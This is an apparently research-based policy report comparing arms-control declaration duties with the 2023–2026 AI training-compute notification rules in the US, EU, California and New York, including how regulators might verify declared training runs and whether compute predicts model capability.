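Nothing in these debates shows that negotiators considered and rejected a duty to report achievements. The scholarship on verification mostly addresses why states limit some weapons and not others. The reasons for preferring activity triggers are therefore largely inferred from the agreements governments signed, their statements about inspections and their behavior when they had no duty to declare anything.

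### Events that outsiders can see and date

The simplest explanation is that outsiders can see many activities, so they can check a declaration against the event. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) shows how heavily governments relied on this between the world wars. In 1932 the British Admiralty argued that nobody needed inspectors to find out how many ships a navy had or how large their guns were. It accepted that spies would miss a small excess of tonnage but expected them to notice a large one. The *Yamato*'s 18-inch guns later showed that the Admiralty had been too confident about guns, but a battleship under construction is hard to hide.

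The visibility of an activity explains the later declaration duties less well. States report both nuclear research that involves no nuclear material and laboratories that study defences against disease, although little of either is visible by satellite.

An activity also usually has a date, while people may disagree for years about whether a state has achieved a capability. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that agreements work better when states are clear about what a rule covers, and that rules a state can break by accident are harder to keep. In their example, German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, and British and German restraint on bombing cities collapsed. A state may not know what it has achieved, so it could easily break a duty to declare achievements without meaning to.

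Drafters can reduce this problem by choosing something measurable, as they did with throw-weight. The problem is therefore greatest for broad capabilities such as "able to build a nuclear weapon", which depend on many separate skills and on how reliable the result has to be.

### Warning of an event, and fear of attack

Timing better explains the duties to declare launches and exercises, because a notice can prevent a false alarm only if it arrives beforehand. War on the Rocks (2026) adds that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter an aggressor, but that departures from the behaviour they lead others to expect can provide early warning. A report that a missile has become more accurate would neither prevent a false alarm nor provide such a warning. However, timing explains only agreements meant to prevent false alarms or surprise, and nuclear safeguards and warhead limits also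 rely on activity triggers, though they have other purposes.

Declaring an achievement could also correct a rival's wrong estimate of a state's strength. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes such a mistake before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. If the Russians had known this too, they might have offered better terms.

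Fearon gives two reasons why Japan could not just tell Russia how strong its army was. Russia would have had no reason to believe a flattering account, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win. In his formal model, if a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears, because a weak state would claim strength as readily as a strong one. A duty to report achievements has the same problem unless someone can check the reports or punish false ones.

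News that a capability is nearly ready might also provoke an attack to stop it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that peace prevails when rivals can see a military investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. When rivals cannot see it, a state may be tempted to arm secretly and present them with a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence.

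Fear of attack is a good reason to hide a whole weapons programme, but it does not explain why states would rather declare activities than achievements. If anything, it should make them prefer to declare achievements, because an attacker can use a notice about construction to strike before a bomb is finished, while a notice that the bomb is finished comes too late for that. Iraq's Osirak reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it had begun operating.

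The argument works better from the point of view of the state receiving the notice, which wants to know about an investment early enough to respond by negotiating, building its own weapons or threatening force. The waiting period in the 1936 naval treaty and the IAEA's earlier deadline for new plants both served this purpose. If states had declared achievements instead, other governments would have learned of the ship or plant only once it existed.

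### What a declaration gives away

Declarations can reveal more than the declaring state intends, and Coe and Vaynman build their account of arms control around this problem. In their model, one state could arm secretly and a rival wants to prevent it. A deal has to be transparent enough for the rival to catch cheating, but not so transparent that the rival learns enough to do better by attacking or winning an arms race. They count voluntary reporting as a form of transparency, along with inspections and overflights, because a rival may infer information that the declaring state left out of its report.

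Ignoring the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding arming and conflict, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than after punishment.

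With the invented values S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, a rival must have at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting an effort that has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 94 per cent. Suppose also that any monitoring with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would show the rival where to strike. A deal is then possible for the slower programme, with a 10 per cent chance of success, if the chance of detection is between 39 and 60 per cent. No deal is possible for the faster one. Daley applies the same trade-off to declared AI training runs.

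The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when the effort succeeds, so declaring success would add nothing, and monitoring is useful only for detecting the effort before it succeeds. This assumption is reasonable for a fleet but less so for nuclear weapons stored in a vault. South Africa, for example, kept its first bomb secret for about fourteen years.

The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly strong. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how little war material it had. Ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War, although in later years it had no banned weapons left and by 1996 it had suspended its programmes. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety, since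 the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also organised his bodyguard and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, much as Britain had read Japan's silence in 1938, but this time the inference was wrong.

As the British example shows, honest achievement notices would expose weakness. If every state reports each new capability, a state that reports nothing reveals to its rivals that it is not making progress. Activity notices reveal less about such weaknesses, since a navy can announce a ship without disclosing whether it has enough shells.

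In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. They classify 24 kinds of armament by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, closer monitoring is needed, and closer monitoring of a highly integrated technology exposes more unrelated secrets.

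Long-range missiles in the 1970s had few uses and were easy to tell apart from civilian technology, since a silo at an isolated base looked nothing like a civilian space-launch centre. Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but most of the work takes place in specialised plants, so states could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else. Warships are easy to recognise, but shipyards hold many other secrets, so navies have mostly accepted only monitoring from a distance. Drones and cyber weapons are widely used and hard to distinguish from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", in which states have reached almost no agreements.

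The two accounts differ somewhat on why the superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman emphasise that satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe accept this but add that missiles had become easier to distinguish from civilian rockets. Both changes probably helped, and both would also have made notices easier to check.

Some capabilities stop working once an opponent knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts these with a new tank or missile, which still works after the enemy learns of it. In the 1960s the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviet Union developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. A duty to report the achievement would have destroyed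 much of its value.

Governments do sometimes reveal such capabilities to impress an opponent. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long find this more likely when somebody could duplicate the capability anyway and when the opponent may struggle to counter it. Their earlier essay describes how the United States let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that American stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, draws a more general distinction between showing that a capability works and revealing how. A navy might show that it can hit ships at several hundred miles and still hide the technical details of the missile. An achievement duty could likewise require a state to declare whether it has passed a stated range, but nothing about the design. Such a duty would still be a poor fit for submarine tracking, where states need to hide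 the success itself.

### Announcing a bomb, or keeping quiet

Most of these explanations predict that states will hide new capabilities, but several have announced nuclear weapons without any duty to do so. India exploded three devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee announced the first tests within hours and soon declared that India was a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May and announced the tests just as quickly.

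Neither country belonged to the NPT, so neither was confessing to a breach. Each wanted to deter the other, and a nuclear weapon keeps its value when the enemy knows about it, which fits Green and Long's distinction well. The tests also dealt with Fearon's problem, because instruments around the world recorded explosions that no state without a working device could have produced.

However, the announcements came late. Pakistan could probably have assembled a weapon by the late 1980s. Under a 1985 American law, most aid to Pakistan could continue only if the president certified every year that the country did not have a nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so while they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In 1990, after those forces had left, President George H. W. Bush declined. A truthful declaration in the 1980s would have cost Pakistan a great deal of money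 and put the American government in a difficult position.

The Indian case also shows how hard it can be to establish what a state has achieved. India said one of the devices was a thermonuclear weapon, a much more powerful type, with a yield of about 45 kilotons. Most foreign seismologists estimated that all the explosions on 11 May together produced less than half of that. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior scientist who had helped organise the tests, said the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its design, but the Indian government rejected his claim. If India had been under a duty to report a first thermonuclear weapon, it might have reported in good faith something it had not achieved.

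North Korea claimed to have nuclear weapons before it tested one. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and a year later it let an American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, handle a jar of what appeared to be plutonium metal. Hecker reported that he had seen no proof that North Korea could turn the metal into a bomb. On 10 February 2005 the foreign ministry said that the country had manufactured nuclear weapons. Other governments took this seriously but could not confirm it.

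On 3 October 2006 North Korea announced that it would carry out a nuclear test, and it did so six days later. Shortly before the test it told China to expect a yield of about four kilotons, but American intelligence later estimated less than one. North Korea had given accurate notice of the test despite getting the yield wrong, and observers could still conclude that the device had produced a nuclear explosion. The case also supports the argument about self-incrimination, because North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons only after saying it was no longer bound by the treaty that banned them.

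These governments spoke despite any fear of a preventive attack, perhaps because it was by then too late to stop them. Pakistan did worry about an attack in the last hours before its tests. During the night of 27 May 1998, it told the Indian high commissioner that it had information about a planned attack on its nuclear sites. India denied this.

India and Pakistan both announced nuclear tests in May 1998, but when they negotiated at Lahore the following February, neither accepted a duty to announce future military achievements. They kept to the usual triggers, agreeing to notify each other of ballistic missile tests in advance and of nuclear accidents and unexplained incidents immediately. They also continued to exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January, under an older agreement not to attack those sites.

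Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although most governments believe it has had them since about 1967. In November 1968 American officials asked what Israel meant by its promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or publicly acknowledged had not been introduced. The American negotiator, Paul Warnke, thought physical possession counted as introduction. Under Rabin's definition, a duty to report the introduction of a weapon would never require a state to reveal a secret one, because public acknowledgement would be part of what triggered the duty.

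President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently reached an understanding about Israel's nuclear weapons when they met on 26 September 1969. No official text is public, but historians have reconstructed its terms from later documents. Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT and to accept American visits to its reactor at Dimona. In July, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had told him that the minimum American aim might be to keep Israeli possession from becoming an established international fact. A declaration could have pushed Arab governments to seek their own weapons or Soviet protection.

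Israel kept its policy of silence even after 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a newspaper photographs and a detailed account of the work there, so the policy had little to do with protecting a technical secret. Much of the harm that Israel and the United States wanted to avoid would have come from an official statement. As with American aid to Pakistan, the United States would have received the declaration and also preferred not to have it. The usual explanations concentrate on what the declaring state has to lose.

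### Where achievement duties have worked

Self-incrimination is the most convincing explanation for prohibited weapons. A government that has secretly built a banned weapon has already accepted the risk of getting caught, and another duty to declare it is unlikely to make it confess. This explanation does not cover capabilities that a treaty allows, such as more accurate missiles, for which secrecy and the difficulty of checking probably matter most. The desire for early warning helps explain why the states receiving declarations also settled for activities. Fear of attack explains why states conceal capabilities in general, but not why they agreed to declare activities rather than achievements. The concern that a capability loses value once disclosed matters mainly when an opponent could counter it.

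Negotiators may also have felt less need for duties to declare achievements because activity notices, such as those on warships in 1936, already revealed a good deal about capability.

The exceptions suggest that a duty to report an achievement can work when the achievement is lawful. START I's throw-weight reports covered lawful missiles, and the other side could calculate the throw-weight for itself. A police force's new riot-control agent is harder to observe, but the government has little reason to hide it because it is lawful too.

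The American law on atomic inventions keeps reports within the inventor's own government. It also gives some inventors a reason to comply, since those who have reported and lack any other claim to payment may apply for an award. States have no government above them, although an international body that kept reports confidential might partly meet the same need.

The duty to demonstrate new equipment in Europe begins when the equipment is deployed, so it does not depend on judgements about performance. Declarations made on joining a disarmament treaty work because the new member can lawfully destroy what it declares, as India did with its mustard agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no similar provision for a member that makes chemical weapons after joining.

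None of these duties led to a prompt report of a capability that was new, forbidden and hard to detect from outside. South Korea's disclosure of its laser enrichment came close, but it was four years late.

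## 2023 to 2026: the first AI notification rules count training compute

The first governments to write notification rules for AI wanted early warning of models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Their rules rely mostly on training compute, because a company can estimate it before the model exists. The rules bind companies rather than states, so the government that receives the notices can also punish a company that fails to send one.

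### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. It defined these models partly by capability, as broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. But until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so companies did not have to judge whether a model was that capable. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

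A company had to report its ongoing and planned training, who held the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces), and how it protected the training and the weights from theft and interference. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws and dangerous uses. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the report had to include the results of any the company had already run that dealt with biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or the model's ability to copy itself.

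Both duties had activity triggers, because a company had to report its test results whatever the model scored. But before the guidance appeared, a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, it would take 29 days. The government would therefore have known which sites could carry out a reportable training run in about a month, much as safeguards inspectors know which plants could enrich uranium.

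Foreign developers might be beyond the reach of American law, so the order relied on American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. It directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign customer using their machines to train a large model.

### Quarterly reports to the Commerce Department

In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months.

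Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The first notice would only identify the activities. The bureau would then send questions about training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer.

Fixed dates are convenient for companies but can make a notice late. Suppose a company decides on 16 April to begin a 100-day run on 1 May. Its next notice is due on 15 July, when the run is almost eleven weeks old. Even if the bureau sends its questions that day, the answers are not due until 14 August, five days after the run ends. The six-month planning window would prevent this only if companies usually plan further ahead, as they probably do for runs of this size.

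The proposal handled missing reports better than most arms control agreements do. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have to say so for each of the next seven quarters, so the bureau would notice if a known developer missed a deadline. A company that had never reported would not have to send these statements, so the bureau could learn little from its silence.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year. The bureau would keep the reports confidential, as the government ordinarily does with reports of atomic inventions.

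In November 2024, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction that the proposal was meant to carry out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a new order in 2026 aimed to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models, without licensing or compulsory clearance.

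### The European Union's test and what triggers notice

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the class with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Read literally, this is an achievement trigger. It is awkward to apply because a company would have to compare its model with its rivals' best. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the required level is not fixed, and it rises as other companies improve their models.

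The presumption based on training compute, which applies above 10^25 FLOP, makes the test usable. The Commission may add benchmarks or change the threshold. Until it does, a company must give notice under the guidelines only when its model passes or will pass 10^25 FLOP, or when it makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

A very efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP might match the best in the world and so belong in the systemic-risk class, but on the Commission's reading its developer would not have to send a notice. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, so a court could decide that Article 52, which refers to the capability condition itself, also requires notice of such a model.

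The duty also applies only to a "provider", meaning someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. So a company that trains a model purely for its own research, with no plan to sell access in Europe, probably doesn't have to send a notice, however large the training run.

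### When a company knows

The two-week period can begin before training, once a company knows its model will meet the condition. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate their compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds a model's general abilities. They should notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold, and otherwise keep monitoring their compute use for as long as the model exists, because later training by the same company counts towards the same total.

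Companies learn the figure at different points. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) set out a typical sequence in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's scientific service).

| Stage | Time before training starts | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3 to 12 months | Approximate size, most compute available |
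| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months | Architecture, rough size, amount of data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks | Tested design, better compute estimate |
| Committing resources | Days to 2 weeks | Final configuration, chips allocated |

They recommend notice at the last of these stages, because by then estimates are reliable and the company has not yet spent most of the compute. Elsewhere in the study they place the decision on compute three to four weeks before training, so the timing is only approximate. They had little public information, since developers seldom describe their planning.

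The duty depends on whether a run will exceed the threshold, and a company can know that long before it knows the exact total. If it plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the actual total could be ten times smaller and still exceed 10^25. The company can therefore reasonably foresee a notifiable run at the infrastructure stage, months earlier than the study recommends. Uncertainty that remains late in the process is a problem mainly for runs close to the threshold.

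The sequence also depends on a run having a beginning. Some developers may move towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model without committing to a total amount of compute at any single moment. Erben and colleagues suggest that a company should then have to give notice when it commits to a programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a stated time.

### Dating the notice for an invented model

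Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters (another word for weights) and will train it on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

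6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

At 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the training run would use more than twice the EU threshold. With 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would take about 69 days.

Suppose the company settles the plan and the estimate on 1 March 2027 and starts training on 10 March. It must notify the Commission without delay, and by 15 March at the latest. The run passes 10^25 FLOP around 8 April and ends around 18 May. If the Act counted only from when the model met the threshold, the deadline would be 22 April, so including the point at which the company foresees meeting it makes the deadline 38 days earlier. The company can still begin training before it sends the notice, because the Act has no equivalent of the 1936 naval treaty's four-month wait between notice and construction.

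Under the guidelines, the company should report its compute estimate to two significant figures, here 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it calculated the figure. A notice with only these two items would leave out where the chips are, what the model is for and what the company expects it to be able to do. Erben and colleagues would add the length of the run, the number and type of chips, how efficiently the company expects to use them, and the model's basic design. They would also require a fuller report once training ends and another when the model is final, because the early notice comes before anyone can test the model.

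Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate. If the hypothetical model used 50 billion parameters per token, the estimate would fall to 6 × 10^24 FLOP and no notice would be due. If the company later used another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model to reason better, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks for giving notice would begin when the company knew the total would reach 10^25.

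### How exact the count can be

The formula works well for ordinary language models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. A company can also start from its hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves, typically between 20 and 60 per cent. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. A model that one method puts at 1.3 × 10^25 could therefore fall below the threshold under the other. Seismologists had a similar problem with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, but an AI developer has the records of its own training run.

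Deciding which training compute to count is harder than calculating it. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, or build a new model by combining several old ones. If a company combines ten models that each took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total is 9 × 10^25 if it counts all ten, or 9 × 10^24 if it counts only one. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a company could use this rule to hide compute, but they had seen no evidence of this.

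They also thought the EU threshold was too low and recommended 10^26. They estimated that a 10^25 run costs roughly 7 million dollars, which many companies can afford. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 by dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator could hardly examine 2,000 models in depth, but a higher threshold would exempt some capable models from notification.

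### Contesting the presumption, and designation without a notice

A company that contests the systemic-risk classification in its notice has the burden of proof. The guidelines tell it to supply what it knows about the model's abilities, including forecast benchmark scores if training has not finished, and strongly advise it to describe the architecture and data. A company that accepts the classification can send a much shorter notice, so the Commission receives the fullest accounts of capability from companies that want to show their models are weak.

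The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the systemic-risk class, because a model with good safeguards can still have dangerous abilities. The company must keep assessing and reducing risks while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must let the company respond to a draft decision. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the class, but the company must notify again when an important fact changes, for instance if the finished model performs much better than forecast.

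The Commission can also designate a model without a notice, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output, according to the law firm Paul Weiss in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The Commission could designate the efficient model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP this way, but only after it or its experts had found out about the model. The company may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the class.

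According to EUbusiness, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies based on training compute. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of certain risk assessments, apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. The law does not require a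 company to announce a training run. The invented model above would have to use more than four times as much compute before its developer came under the law.

Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely. It uses the same compute and revenue figures and takes effect in January 2027. It adds a registration duty, under which large developers must file a statement with a new state office identifying themselves and their owners, and keep it up to date.

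Registration is closer to a status declaration than to notice of an activity, because it describes the company and includes little about any particular training run. It gives the state a list of developers to question, and if a company known to train very large models is missing from the list, its absence is easy to spot. But a registered company could begin a run ten times larger than its last without having to tell New York in advance.

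### Checking a declared run

A regulator that receives a notice has to decide whether the figure is true. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring two estimates of training compute, one from the model's parameters and tokens and one from the chips, because a company that understates its compute would then have to falsify two sets of records consistently.

Suppose the developer of the invented model declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^25, but gives truthful figures for its chips and training time. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the declaration implies that the company achieved only 13 per cent of that speed, well below the usual range. The Commission could ask why and compare the answer with electricity records.

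The study suggests treating a gap of more than ten times between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold seems too high, since the developer in this example needs to understate its compute by only a factor of three to escape the duty. A lower threshold for starting an inquiry, perhaps just above the twofold gap that honest estimates can produce, would catch more violations but also flag some innocent developers. Whatever the threshold, a company can defeat the comparison by falsifying the chip records as well. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents cannot reliably detect fraud without access to the hardware.

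Cloud companies could supply independent evidence when a developer rents their chips. For billing and performance monitoring, they already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and on what kind of network. Tens of thousands of chips connected by a fast network for two months suggest a large training run, but the records give only an upper limit on its size because the customer may have spent part of the time on other work. The method is much weaker when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, or when a developer divides its training among several providers. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation.

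### Looking for undeclared runs

An inspector looking for undeclared training runs has no notification to start from, so most proposals begin with the hardware. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must to prevent money laundering. They could also map the big clusters using company announcements, records of chip sales, satellite images and electricity use. Meta, for example, announced it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A list of the sites able to train a model above the threshold would be fairly short if the threshold were high, but harder to keep complete at 10^25 FLOP.

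Satellite photographs can show a data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions from users of an old one. To tell training from other work, an inspector would need records from inside, such as the pattern of traffic between chips, and a company hiding a training run would have reason to withhold or alter them.

A regulator could also check a developer's declaration against the finished model's test scores. Larger training runs tend to produce better scores, so a model that scores far above what its declared compute would predict should prompt questions. But a more efficient training method would produce the same mismatch as a false declaration, and the regulator could not run this check until outsiders were able to test the model. Employees could reveal a hidden run much earlier. EU law already protects people who report breaches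 of the AI Act, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when declarations did not, though a regulator cannot count on someone coming forward.

Erben and colleagues present these methods as options and report no trial in which a regulator found a training run that a company was trying to hide. They also say it is unclear whether the AI Act authorises the Commission to demand customer data from cloud providers. Under the most thorough proposal, chips would record their own activity for inspectors to read and would be tracked from factory to data centre. This could in principle expose both false and missing declarations. According to the study, the technology is not yet available, and using it everywhere would require chipmakers, cloud companies, developers and governments around the world to cooperate.

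## 2024 to 2026: how well a declared training run predicts what a model can do

Notification rules based on training compute assume that larger training runs produce more capable models. Governments wrote laws that rely on this assumption, but researchers were disputing it in 2024, before most of those laws took effect.

### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, made the fullest case for compute. They wrote that more training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Lower loss usually goes with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Because each of these correlations is imperfect, they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

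They still preferred training compute as an initial filter. A company can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Evaluations are more informative about risk, but they come later and cost more, and a company can game them by choosing favourable tests. In their scheme, a regulator would use compute to decide which models deserve attention, and evaluations to decide which safeguards those models need.

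Sara Hooker, then head of a research lab at the language model developer Cohere, called compute thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that small models were overtaking much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many.

That comparison overstates the point somewhat, because the compute estimate also depends on the number of training tokens. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, the two runs took about 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the smaller model was still better with about a fifth of the compute.

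Hooker also objected that the rules ignored computation after training, and that nobody could say which abilities would appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged what the thresholds were for. But all three consider compute a crude measure and want regulators to use others as well. They disagree mainly about whether a crude filter is worth having and how fast it will get worse. Heim and Koessler expected any decline to be gradual. They cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, but thought these unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

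### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, yet did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch AI's figures are estimates.

It attributes the reversal to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in steps before answering. From about September 2024, new training methods for these models let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could reach the same level with $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of later training. The saving is uncertain and varies between tests.

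*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to place 179 models on one scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5 was about a year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5, which had probably taken more compute to train. Part of that lead came from testing GPT-5 in a setting that lets it reason at length.

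Compute seems to predict ability fairly well among models made the same way, but much less well when the method changes. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, all from 2024, to estimate how scores rise with pretraining when the method hardly changes. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as that trend predicted.

For a notification rule, the reversal matters most if it leaves a better model below the threshold. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models used less than about 6 × 10^25. Many would still require notice in the EU, but all would fall below the 10^26 threshold that California and New York chose. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the news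 site Transformer, had defended thresholds on the grounds that the most advanced language models were consistently those with the most training compute, but this was no longer true by late 2025.

### Adding ability after the main training run

Much of GPT-5's improvement came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as coding tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This can take little compute compared with pretraining. A company could pretrain a model with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then spend a fifth of its total compute on reinforcement learning, roughly the share that Erben and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The total would be 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. If the new methods save as much pretraining compute as Epoch AI estimates, the model could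 match an older one that took nearly ten times as much compute.

Opinion has moved towards counting this later training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent and developers repeat it many times on the same model. A year later the Erben study, which Heim co-wrote, recommended counting by default all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model. Counting later training makes sense now that reinforcement learning is growing quickly, but it would not put the model described above over the threshold, because that model's total already includes it.

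A separate threshold for later training would cover this case. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed AI treaties, lists one proposal that limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, and the company in the example would use almost twenty times that. But 10^23 FLOP is only 1 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP run, so a notification threshold at that level would also cover a lot of ordinary fine-tuning.

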